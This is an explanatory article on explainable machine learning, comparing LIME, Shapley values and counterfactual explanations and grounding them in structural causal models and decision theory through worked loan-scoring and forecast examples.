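# Causal Models and Decision Theory as Foundations for Explaining Machine Learning Predictions

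## What are post-hoc explanations, causal models and decision theory?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make models' predictions understandable to people. Many of its tools produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's predictions that an analyst works out after training, without changing the model. A bank might want one for a credit score, or a doctor for a diagnosis. Some models, such as short decision trees, are simple enough to understand without these tools, but the most accurate models often are not.

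A causal model describes mathematically how variables depend on one another, precisely enough to compute what would happen if someone changed one of them. Decision theory is the formal study of choice under uncertainty. Researchers have brought both into explainable AI from other fields because "why?" can mean several questions, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

In an invented example, a bank scores loan applicants by adding three times their savings to their income and subtracting twice their debts, all in thousands of pounds. It lends to anyone who scores at least 31. An applicant with an income of £30,000, savings of £5,000 and debts of £12,000 scores 21, so the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant scores 38. Three analysts set out to explain the refusal.

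| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Points per extra £1,000 | Points relative to the average | Change that would win approval | That change in units of typical spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £40,000 | +1 | −10 | +£10,000 | 1.4 |
| Savings | £5,000 | £6,000 | +3 | −3 | +£3,333 | 1.7 |
| Debts | £12,000 | £10,000 | −2 | −4 | −£5,000 | 1.0 |

An analyst who looks at how sensitive the score is to each feature will name savings. One who compares the applicant with the average will name income, which accounts for 10 of the 17 missing points. A third, who looks for the nearest case that the bank would have accepted, will name debts. This analyst measures each change against how much that feature usually varies between applicants (£7,000 for income, £2,000 for savings, £5,000 for debts). All three calculated correctly. The bank's formula is completely transparent,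 so the disagreement isn't caused by the model being a black box.

Explanation methods also disagree on real models. Krishna and colleagues interviewed practising data scientists and found that such disagreement is common in their work, according to *XALIGN* (2026). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, across six methods and four benchmarks, the median rank correlations between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable were below 0.5. Practitioners cannot reliably resolve such conflicts, according to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026). Often there may be nothing to resolve, since the most commonly reported disagreements are between methods that compute different quantities, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out.

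### Three ways to explain a prediction

In supervised learning, an algorithm uses examples with known outcomes to fit a function $f$ that turns a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a prediction $f(x)$. A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the behaviour of $f$ over all its inputs. The two can differ because a feature that matters overall may be irrelevant to a particular case. The three methods below are local. In their basic form, they need little more than the ability to run $f$ on inputs and see the outputs, so an analyst can apply them to almost any model.

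Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. A function that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be close to a straight line around a single point, and LIME estimates that line. The analyst first redescribes the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. The algorithm then switches off random subsets of these parts, runs $f$ on each altered case $z$, and gives more weight to the results for cases closer to $x$. A case at distance $D$ from $x$ gets the weight $\pi_x(z) = e^{-(D/\sigma)^2}$, so a larger $\sigma$ lets more distant cases count. Finally the algorithm fits a simple model $g$ to the weighted results:

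$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ is the on/off description of $z$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for the complexity of $g$. In the original experiments $g$ was linear and the penalty limited the number of non-zero weights to a fixed maximum, so the output was a short list of words or patches, each with its weight.

Such a list can be very useful for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME then gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. But Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. If $f$ is highly nonlinear even close to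 $x$, no linear model will be faithful to it, and no list of image patches can show that a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned. The explanation can also depend on the chosen width of the neighbourhood. *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (Watson, 2021), a doctoral thesis, reproduces an example in which linear approximations to the same function at the same point differ vastly because their ranges differ.

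Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features and the winnings are the gap between the prediction and some baseline, usually the average prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the amount by which the prediction moves from the baseline when only the features in the set $S$ are known. (Exactly how to fill in the unknown ones, the choice of value function, is a large dispute of its own.) The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

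$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what $j$ adds once the features in $S$ are known. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. For example, suppose a model has two features, and knowing the first alone moves the prediction by 10, knowing the second alone moves it by 0, and knowing both moves it by 30. The first feature adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. The second adds 0 or 20, so its value is 10.

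Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, lists the four axioms that single out this formula:

- Efficiency: the attributions and the baseline add up to the prediction.
- Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Sensitivity: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same attribution.

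No other rule satisfies all four. They guarantee a principled division of any $v$, but they don't establish whether $v$ was the right thing to divide. The formula takes a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so practical tools approximate it.

SHAP is the best-known of these tools. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same additive form, and that a particular choice of weights makes LIME's regression return Shapley values exactly. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the model's weight times the feature's distance from its average. This is the "relative to the average" column in the loan table. The "points per extra £1,000" column is what a LIME-style regression would return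 if the analyst varied the amounts themselves. If the analyst instead used on/off switches, as the original LIME does, with "off" meaning "replace by the average" and no penalty for complexity, the regression would return −10, −3 and −4, so changing how the inputs are described is enough to move the blame from savings to income.

A counterfactual explanation has no weights. It is a case similar to the actual one for which the model gives a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received an offer with £45,000. To find the case $x'$ that achieves a target output $y'$, they solve

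$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

In practice the algorithm increases $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target, while the distance $d$ keeps $x'$ near the original. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of its spread. Minimizing a sum of absolute differences tends to change only a few features, which makes the result easy to state in a sentence.

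The counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school results from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, and computed what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance (with race restricted to its two recorded values) gave a counterfactual grade average of 8.4. The spread-adjusted distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9. For both Black students in the sample, the counterfactual also changed the student's race to white, which exposed a dependence on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways in which the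 decision depends on the facts.

This procedure ignores how changing one feature would affect the others. Wachter and colleagues deliberately omit causal models because these are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed the later algorithms, found that they also lack a causal basis, and concluded that they can present spurious correlations as causes. How serious this is seems to depend on how the explanation is used. An applicant checking the bank's records for a typing error is right to vary one entry at a time, because a typo in the income field doesn't affect the savings field. An applicant seeking recourse, meaning actions that would lead to a better decision, needs to know what else those actions would change.

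### Structural causal models

The standard tool for that is the structural causal model, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a tuple $\langle U, V, F, P(U) \rangle$. $U$ is a set of background variables, whose values are determined by factors outside the model. $V$ is a set of variables inside the model. $F$ contains one function for each variable in $V$, which computes that variable's value from its direct causes and its background variables. $P(U)$ is a probability distribution over the background variables. The model's graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function uses it.

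Two of the loan features will do as an example. Suppose that, in thousands of pounds,

$$\text{Income} = U_1, \qquad \text{Savings} = 0.2 \times \text{Income} - 2 + U_2$$

where $U_1$ has mean 40 and standard deviation 10, $U_2$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The graph has a single arrow, from income to savings. $U_2$ stands for whatever makes a person more or less thrifty than others on the same income.

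An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets the variable $X$ to the value $x$ from outside the system. In the equations, this means replacing the function that normally computes $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaving every other function unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process that comes from outside the system in the appropriate way and need not involve human action.

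We can now distinguish three kinds of query. An observational query is about what one fact indicates about another. If the bank sees that somebody has savings of £8,000, its best estimate of their income is £45,000, above the average, because people with more savings tend to earn more. An interventional query is about what would follow from an action. If a relative's gift brings somebody's savings up to £8,000, the best estimate of their income remains £40,000, because $do(\text{Savings} = 8)$ replaces the savings equation and leaves the income equation unchanged. A counterfactual query is about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen. An example is how much the refused applicant would have had in savings if their income had been £40,000.

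The computation has three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the background conditions from the facts. The applicant earns 30 and has saved 5, while the equation without its background term gives $0.2 \times 30 - 2 = 4$, so $U_2 = 1$. The applicant has therefore saved £1,000 more than is usual at that income. The second step, action, is to replace the income equation with $\text{Income} = 40$. The third, prediction, is to run the altered model with the inferred background, which gives $0.2 \times 40 - 2 + 1 = 7$. The applicant would have had £7,000 in savings. The average person on that income has £6,000, and the applicant would have had £1,000 more because $U_2$ is still 1.

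This procedure covers all three kinds of query. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains that leaving the action step empty gives an observational query, and leaving the abduction step empty gives an interventional one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines a counterfactual in a structural causal model by these three steps, so there is no further fact for the computation to match. This definition keeps the background conditions and changes a causal law, while *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops an alternative that keeps the laws and lets the background conditions differ.

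Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observational data almost never determine the answers to interventional queries, and that even perfect experiments almost never determine the answers to counterfactual ones. In the savings model, for example, suppose that thrift reversed its effect above an income of £35,000, so that the equation subtracted $U_2$ there instead of adding it. Since $U_2$ is symmetric around zero, no survey or experiment could distinguish this population from the original one. Yet the refused applicant would have had £5,000 on the higher income instead of £7,000. The £7,000 figure therefore depends on an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

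The causal model changes the explanation of the refusal, even though the bank's formula stays the same. If savings stay fixed, the applicant needs an income of £40,000 to reach the pass mark. If savings rise with income, as in the original model, each extra £1,000 of income brings £200 of savings and adds 1.6 points, so £36,250 is enough. That rise of £6,250 is 0.9 units of typical spread, compared with 1.0 for debts. Income therefore replaces debts as the nearest way to approval, if we count only the change that the applicant has to make directly.

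### Expected utility and the value of a forecast

Decision theory starts from an agent who must choose one of several actions without knowing which of several states of the world obtains. A utility function $u(a, h)$ gives a number for how good action $a$ is in state $h$. A credence function $p(h \mid E)$ gives the agent's degree of belief in each state given the evidence $E$. The expected utility of an action is its average utility across the states, weighted by credence:

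$$\mathbb{E}[u(a, h) \mid E] = \sum_h p(h \mid E)\,u(a, h)$$

A rational agent picks an action for which this number is highest. The theory is normative, and Watson notes in the thesis that people depart from it in well-documented ways. The thesis illustrates the theory with a man called Jones who is deciding whether to pack an umbrella.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 1 | −1 |
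| Leave it at home | −2 | 0 |

If Jones thinks the chance of rain is 50%, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$, and leaving it has an expected utility of $0.5 \times (-2) + 0.5 \times 0 = -1$, so he should take it. Then he sees a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 10%. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of −0.8 and leaving it −0.2, so he should leave it. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance of rain is 25%.

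How much was the forecast worth? Jones's best option has gone from 0 to −0.2, which makes it look as though the forecast did harm. That comparison is wrong, because 0 was what he expected when he believed that rain was as likely as not. By his new credence, the umbrella he would otherwise have carried is worth −0.8, and the forecast has saved him 0.6. To know what access to forecasts is worth before seeing one, Jones has to average over everything that the forecast might be:

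$$\text{value of information} = \mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,h) \mid s]\Bigr] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,h)]$$

where $s$ is the signal. Watson's example does not fix the other possible forecasts, so suppose that there is just one, a 90% chance of rain, and that the two are equally likely. (They then average to the 50% that Jones started with, as they must if his credences are coherent.) After a 90% forecast he takes the umbrella and expects 0.8. The average over the two forecasts is $0.5 \times (-0.2) + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.3$. Without a forecast his best option was worth 0, so the forecast is worth 0.3. A perfect forecast would be worth 0.5.

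A weaker forecast, which only ever gives 40% or 60%, is informative, and Jones should adjust his beliefs each time he sees it. But it has no value to him, because both numbers are above 25% and he takes the umbrella either way. For an agent like Jones, free information has value only if some possible signal would change what he does.

The same reasoning applies if the signal is an explanation. Watson gives the example of a loan applicant who suspects discrimination. The actions are to sue or not, the states are that the model is biased or unbiased, and the explanation is evidence about which state is true. People also use explanations to check a model before they deploy it, to learn about the process that generated the data, and to find out how to get a different result. Each task has its own actions and consequences of error, so an explanation that is valuable for one could be worthless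 for another.

### What people want to know when they ask why

The philosopher James Woodward argues that a causal explanation should let people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". For the refused applicant, these include what the score would have been with more wealth or at a greater age. On the account Watson takes from Woodward, an explanation needs a causal model that correctly gives the actual outcome from the actual inputs. There must also be some possible intervention on the inputs that would have changed the outcome, and the causal model must correctly give the new outcome. Such questions are unusually easy to answer for trained models. A laboratory experiment may be slow, expensive or inconclusive, while a fitted model returns an output for any well-formed input, typically with little time or money, and nearly always gives the same output for the same input.

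There is no end to such questions, so we need a way to pick out the relevant ones. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people's why-questions are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they leave the alternative unspoken. Miller calls the actual event the fact and the alternative the foil. For a prediction, the foil is the contrastive outcome. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

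The loan explanations differ in this respect. The Shapley values account for the 17 points between the applicant and the average. An applicant who asks why the bank refused rather than accepted is asking about the 10 points between their score and the pass mark, which the counterfactual explanation addresses. The applicant could just as naturally choose another foil, and ask why a neighbour got a loan when they did not, or why the bank accepted them last year but refused them now. Neither the average applicant nor the nearest acceptable one is the right comparison for those questions.

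Not everybody accepts that all why-questions have a foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that some are about a plain fact, are usually asked out of curiosity, and need an uninterrupted causal story as an answer. Miller's evidence is also mostly about how people explain things to each other, and extending it to software takes a further argument. Even so, it is a better starting point than researchers' own intuition of what a good explanation is, which by Miller's account is mostly what the field had been using.

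### Known difficulties

These methods share several difficulties, most of which appear in the loan case. First, it is often unclear which question an explanation is meant to answer. £40,000 and £36,250 are both correct answers to "what income would have been enough?" The first holds everything else in the bank's formula fixed, while the second assumes that the person's savings grow with earnings. Most software does not record which one the user meant.

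Features also depend on each other. To compute Shapley values, many tools fill in the missing features as though they were independent of the known ones, and so evaluate the model on combinations that may be impossible. According to Watson, critics object to giving weight to impossible cases, while defenders reply that the model treats its inputs as separate and that taking the dependence into account can give credit to a feature the model ignores.

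Current methods usually don't consider who is asking for an explanation. Watson objects that they take only a model and a dataset, so an applicant, an auditor and an engineer with the same input all get the same explanation. Even if that explanation is accurate, it may not help any of them, just as a forecast that only ever gives 40% or 60% can be accurate without changing anyone's decision.

The remaining difficulty is testing. A new drug or statistical procedure has to survive attempts, with known error rates, to show that it fails. In the thesis, Watson finds no comparable standard for most explanation software and reports that some confounding between the predictors is typically enough to make the popular tools fail.

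## Does an explanation concern the model or the world it predicts?

Two incomes would have been enough for the refused loan applicant. The first, £40,000, depends only on the bank's formula. An explanation using this figure is model-level, meaning it covers only how the fitted function turns inputs into outputs. The second, £36,250, also depends on how savings respond to income. An explanation using this figure is system-level, meaning it includes how the features influence one another in the world.

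In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) criticises most explanation methods for "ambiguous fidelity". Few people say whether the faithfulness they all want from explanations is to the model or to the process that generated the data. Watson gives the example of Jack, a patient whom a highly accurate model diagnoses with a rare disease. Jack has no symptoms and the treatment is dangerous, so he wants to know why. Suppose his doctor enters a lower heart rate, leaves everything else the same, and the diagnosis disappears. Jack's heart rate was then a cause of the prediction, but it may not be a cause of the disease, since it could be a proxy for an unmeasured mechanism. The altered patient may also be biologically impossible. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't remove the problem, because a reliable proxy can predict as well as a cause.

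Watson also recounts a real case from Caruana and colleagues (2015), in which a model for triaging pneumonia patients gave those with asthma a low probability of death. The explanation "asthma lowered this patient's predicted risk" was true of the model but dangerously wrong as a claim about patients. Doctors knew that asthmatics were at high risk and sent them quickly to intensive care, and the extra attention lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have denied asthmatics the treatment that made the model's predictions accurate.

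The level of explanation a person needs depends on their goal. If Jack suspects racial discrimination, he needs to know how the model uses race, including anything false it has learned. If his doctor trusts the model and hopes it has picked up an unknown biomarker, the doctor needs a system-level explanation. Watson thinks this distinction resolves a long dispute over which value function to use for attributions, because the two sides are asking about different targets.

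Some evidence suggests that users mostly want to know about the world. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of child-welfare screeners who work with a risk model, separates an explanation's fidelity (how well it describes the model) from its accuracy (how well it generalises to unseen cases). The screeners were mostly interested in accuracy and wanted information about the case in front of them, though the study covers only one profession. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanation tools describe the model by default, and warns that even a correct account of causes inside the model can wrongly suggest causes in the world. If both papers are right, many users probably mistake explanations of the model for explanations of the world.

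### Why a fitted model is easy to question

Causal questions in science are hard for several reasons. A regularity may not continue, an unmeasured common cause may lie behind a correlation, and no patient can both take a drug and not take it. Watson points out that none of this troubles an analyst who asks about a trained model, so long as the model isn't still learning, doesn't sample at random and is open to queries. In the thesis, Watson describes the advantage through three properties of fitted models:

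- Complete: nothing except the input features affects the output.
- Precise: the same input always gives the same output.
- Forthcoming: the model returns an output for any well-formed input, usually quickly and cheaply.

The most important point here is that the features completely determine the output of the model $f$. In a medical survey, richer patients might both take a drug more often and recover more often, which would make the drug look better than it is. When an analyst types a heart rate into $f$, no such common cause can influence both the entry and the output, because the analyst chose the entry. If the analyst sets all the features, the result of the intervention $do(X = x)$ is $f(x)$. Every query is therefore an experiment without confounding. The analyst can also use a query to answer the counterfactual question of what $f$ would have returned for a changed input, without having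 to infer background conditions, since $f$ has none.

Each property can fail. A model that samples at random is precise only in the limit of many draws. COMPAS, a proprietary model that courts in several US states have used to predict reoffending, is not forthcoming. Researchers had to reconstruct it from a dataset of its predictions, and Watson notes that studies of the same dataset reached different conclusions about how far it relied on race. Even when a model is forthcoming, nobody can query every input. A model with 20 features and ten possible values for each has $10^{20}$ inputs. Querying them all would take about three million years at a million queries per second, so the analyst still has to decide which questions are worth asking.

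### When the cause lies outside the model

Suppose a model's inputs include an applicant's postcode but not their race. Intervening on race does not change the output of $f$, because race is not an input, and a company could truthfully report that race has no effect on its model. But postcode is often a strong predictor of race. Watson argues in the thesis that the answer changes once the analyst places $f$ inside a larger causal model with an arrow from race to postcode.

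In an invented example, a bank deducts 8 points from the score of anyone who lives in the south of a city. 70% of group A and 20% of group B live there, because landlords in the rest of the city discriminate against group A. Setting everybody's race to A gives an average deduction of $0.7 \times 8 = 5.6$ points, and setting it to B gives $0.2 \times 8 = 1.6$. Race therefore changes the score by 4 points on average, even though the bank's formula doesn't include race.

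The 4-point effect of race on the score depends on the arrow from race to district. Suppose instead that landlords don't discriminate, and that each family's migration history determined both its race and where it settled. The data would contain the same 70% and 20%, but changing somebody's race without changing their family history would not move them to another district, so the effect of race on the score would be zero. We can't tell which story is true by querying the bank's formula.

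Watson accepts that an analyst who brings in race is "essentially back to square one", because the target is presumably no longer complete, precise or forthcoming. The thesis suggests collecting outside data and fitting an extra model that predicts race from postcode. Such a model can show that postcode is a proxy for race, but estimating an effect of race requires knowing how postcode responds to race. Errors in any such extra model also carry over into the explanation, and depending on the causal graph, the effect may be impossible to determine from the available data.

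In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) propose learning the causal graph instead of assuming it. They apply a causal discovery algorithm to the model's predictions and a set of features that people can understand, which need not be the model's inputs. The algorithm tests which variables are independent given others and discards the graphs that don't fit. The only assumption it requires about the direction of causation is that the prediction doesn't cause the features. In the resulting graph, an arrow from a feature to the prediction means that the feature causes the prediction, a double-headed arrow means that the two share an unmeasured cause, and a third mark means that the algorithm can't rule out confounding.

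In the postcode case, an arrow from race to the prediction would represent discrimination by landlords, and a double-headed arrow would represent the migration history. The algorithm could not tell which is correct from data on race and the predictions alone, so it would need other features that help distinguish them. Even then, its guarantees hold only with unlimited data and under the faithfulness assumption that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow, not two effects that happen to cancel.

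The thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI* distinguishes internally causal methods, which measure the direct effects of a model's input features on its output, from externally causal methods, which measure the indirect effects of real-world concepts on that output. Externally causal methods require more resources. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), for example, reports that its method needs several extra model components and more extensive datasets than those used to train the original model. Improving the predictor's accuracy does not remove the need for this work. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, cites technical results showing that standard predictive models cannot support the causal inferences that purpose-built models can.

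### Is explanation always causal inquiry?

Karimi (2026) makes the much more general claim in *Position* that explainable AI is causal inquiry "in disguise". On this view, the field's disagreements persist because researchers have largely ignored the causal model of the relevant system, which is the ground truth that would settle those disagreements. Karimi sorts explanation methods by six questions and assigns each question to a kind of causal query.

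| Subject | Question | Kind of query |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? | Observational |
| Data | What underlying factors generate the data? | Observational |
| Model | How does the model transform inputs into outputs? | Interventional |
| Model | How do its internal mechanisms work? | Interventional |
| Decision | Why did the model make this decision for this input? | Counterfactual |
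| Decision | Why would the decision differ if the input had been different? | Counterfactual |

Two theorems follow. The sufficiency theorem is that anyone with the true structural causal model can answer all six questions, given standard assumptions such as no unmeasured confounders. This is nearly true by definition, since Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true model's answer. The proof consists of observing, for each question, that a structural causal model determines the answer.

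The necessity theorem follows immediately from one of its assumptions. Under the theorem, a rival causal model that differs from the true one in at least one equation, or in its distribution over background conditions, gives a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one of the six questions. The proof assumes that the questions are a "separating family", which means that for any two different causal models under consideration, at least one question has different answers. Since a wrong model differs from the true one, the assumption already guarantees that some question separates them.

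The assumption can be questioned, because two models with different equations can give the same answer to every question about income and savings. If we replace $+U_2$ with $-U_2$ in the savings equation from the loan example, $\text{Savings} = 0.2 \times \text{Income} - 2 + U_2$, the background variable measures extravagance instead of thrift. Because its distribution is symmetric around zero, the new model gives the same distribution of income and savings, and the same result for every intervention on them. It also gives the same counterfactuals. The refused applicant has $U_2 = -1$ in the new model, and would still have had £7,000 in savings on an income of £40,000.

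Karimi could reply that the question about underlying factors distinguishes the two models, because one cites thrift and the other extravagance. But if one of the six questions asks for the true equations and background variables, only the true model can answer it, so the theorem holds but is trivial. Karimi defends the assumption by arguing that when different graphs imply the same statistical independences, at least one arrow must point the other way, and an intervention would reveal which. This doesn't help with the thrift and extravagance models, which have the same graph.

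The theorem is also about answering all six questions at once. An engineer who wants to know how $f$ transforms inputs into outputs can query $f$, and doesn't need a causal model of how people save. In the proof for this question, Karimi raises hidden common causes and reverse causation. These matter to somebody who only has records of inputs and outputs, but completeness rules them out for somebody who can set the inputs. Karimi assigns questions about data to a causal model of the world, and questions about a model's architecture to a causal model of $f$. The single "true causal model" in the theorems has to contain both, so the theorems combine the two targets that Watson wants to keep apart.

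Karimi answers the complaint that nobody has the true causal model by calling it a normative ideal, like the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given problem. Researchers almost never have that classifier, but they can still judge real classifiers by how close they come to it. The analogy seems weaker than Karimi needs. Researchers can tell which of two classifiers is closer to the optimum by measuring their errors on fresh data, even if the optimum is unknown, but they often can't compare causal models this way. For example, no amount of data would show which of the last section's two models of thrift is closer to the truth. Outside simulations, where the researcher wrote the equations, the ideal can define what a correct explanation is, but researchers often can't measure how far a real one falls short.

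Karimi acknowledges that even with perfect data, causal discovery often recovers only a set of possible graphs, and that the sample it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Karimi therefore recommends approximate models, and gives a good reason for preferring them to purely statistical explanations when conditions change. A change in the world typically alters one causal mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. If a hospital stops sending asthmatics to intensive care, a causal model needs a new equation for who gets intensive care, but it can keep the equations for how asthma and treatment affect survival. The statistical association between asthma and survival would have to be relearned.

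Karimi also concedes that association-based explanations, such as feature importances, may be enough to detect patterns, biases or anomalies, and that how much causal grounding an explanation needs depends on the person's objective. For example, the LIME user who noticed that a classifier of religious posts relied on the word "Posting" found a serious fault without any causal model of newsgroups. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a review that favours causal methods, reports that researchers still debate whether causal explanations are the only useful ones. Karimi's case is strong for explanations that people will act on in the world, but much weaker for explanations in general.

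### Explaining one event

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, set the more modest goal of explaining single events. They observe that data almost never determine a complete structural causal model, and that even a complete model's equations would often be too complicated to help anybody. A "why query" in their framework specifies the causal model, the observed facts, the outcome to explain, and the variables that may appear in the explanation. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they take an explanation to be information about an event's causal history, and in practice a summary of its causes.

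To measure the causes they define the natural total effect of a set of variables $Z$ on an outcome $Y$:

$$\text{NTE}(Z, Y \mid u' \to u) = Y_{Z(u)}(u) - Y_{Z(u')}(u)$$

$u$ stands for the background conditions of the actual case, and $u'$ for those of a case drawn at random from the population. $Z(u')$ is the value $Z$ naturally has in the random case. The second term is therefore the outcome the actual case would have had with the random case's values of $Z$, after everything downstream of $Z$ had responded. Averaging over many random cases gives the effect.

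Using sets of variables handles cases like grass that is wet from both rain and a sprinkler, where removing either one alone would leave the grass wet but removing both would not. The random comparison accounts for why people cite lightning as the cause of a forest fire and not oxygen, though both are causes. Nearly every randomly drawn forest has oxygen, so swapping in its oxygen level changes almost nothing, but swapping in its weather nearly always removes the lightning.

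Lee and colleagues then divide the total among the variables by averaging over all the orders in which one could add them, as Shapley values do. In the loan example, assume that savings depend on income as before and that debts are independent of both. Replacing the applicant's income with a typical £40,000 also raises their savings to £7,000, so their score goes from 21 to 37, and income alone has an effect of −16. Replacing the £7,000 with the typical savings of £6,000 then lowers the score to 34, so savings contribute +3 in this order. If savings come first, they contribute −3 and income −10. The averages are −13 for income and 0 for savings, with −4 for debts in every order. The total is still −17, but the earlier attribution assigned −3 of it to savings. The applicant has saved less than most people because they earn less, but more than others on the same income.

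Lee and colleagues prove that these counterfactual Shapley values meet three criteria:

- Causal admissibility: a variable gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any world consistent with the observed facts.
- Explanatory power: a variable gets a non-zero value if any admissible attribution would give it one.
- Normality: of two causes with the same effect on the outcome, the one that was more abnormal in the positive direction gets the higher value.

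They say that no earlier method meets all three. The proof of explanatory power allows for rare exceptions, such as the zero for savings in the loan example. Savings do affect the score, but the +3 and the −3 happen to cancel. A single number can hide two opposite effects of the same variable, and both would interest the applicant.

This framework defines an explanation much more exactly than "a list of important features" does, and it removes the choice of an arbitrary baseline, but it still requires causal knowledge. In an experiment with images of coloured digits, Lee and colleagues could only bound the counterfactual values from interventional data. Getting exact figures, such as the −13 above, requires assuming equations that the data cannot fully confirm.

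### Do people reason in causal graphs?

Some critics doubt that structural causal models are the right language for explanations that people are meant to understand. Karimi presents their view as an alternative to the paper's own. People seem to reason with intuitive theories, for example of objects that have mass and push one another, and these are richer than a list of variables with arrows between them. People ask how events would have gone without a certain object, or if a reasonable person had made another choice. A causal model represents such changes by setting a variable to a new value, but it isn't obvious which variable could represent an object's absence, or which value counts as reasonable.

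One response is to use causal abstraction to add higher-level variables that match how people think. Critics answer that explanations for people may need different tools, such as probabilistic programs or physics simulations. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* argues, more optimistically, that people need less knowledge of the model's details to interpret causal explanations in everyday concepts. The argument requires that the causal model have the same level of detail as the person's own understanding, which may be imprecise but must not be false.

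The objection is strongest for system-level explanations, where someone has to choose the variables. In a fitted model, the inputs are already fixed. If a bank's model uses only income, savings and debts, the bank can answer every model-level question in those terms. But answering an applicant who asks "what if I had never gone into business with my brother?" requires a causal model that someone built to include that possibility.

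## How should credit be divided among features that depend on each other?

Shapley values depend on what a model would predict from only some of the features, but a fitted model needs a value for every input. The bank's formula can't score an applicant whose savings field is blank, so an analyst fills the blank with many possible amounts and averages the scores. The value function is the rule for choosing these amounts. The three usual rules agree if the features are independent, but otherwise the choice of rule can move credit from one feature to another.

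Let $S$ be the set of known features, $x_S$ their actual values, and $X_R$ the remaining features. All three rules have the form

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_R \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S, X_R)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\bigr]$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the analyst draws the missing values. Watson lists the popular choices of $D$:

- Marginal: $P(X_R)$, the distribution of the missing features in the whole population.
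- Conditional: $P(X_R \mid X_S = x_S)$, their distribution among cases that share the known values.
- Interventional: $P(X_R \mid do(X_S = x_S))$, their distribution if somebody set the known features to those values in the world.

The names are confusing. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use "interventional" for the marginal rule because they intervene on the model's inputs, not on the world. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) follows this usage and uses "causal Shapley values" for attributions that rely on a causal graph of the features.

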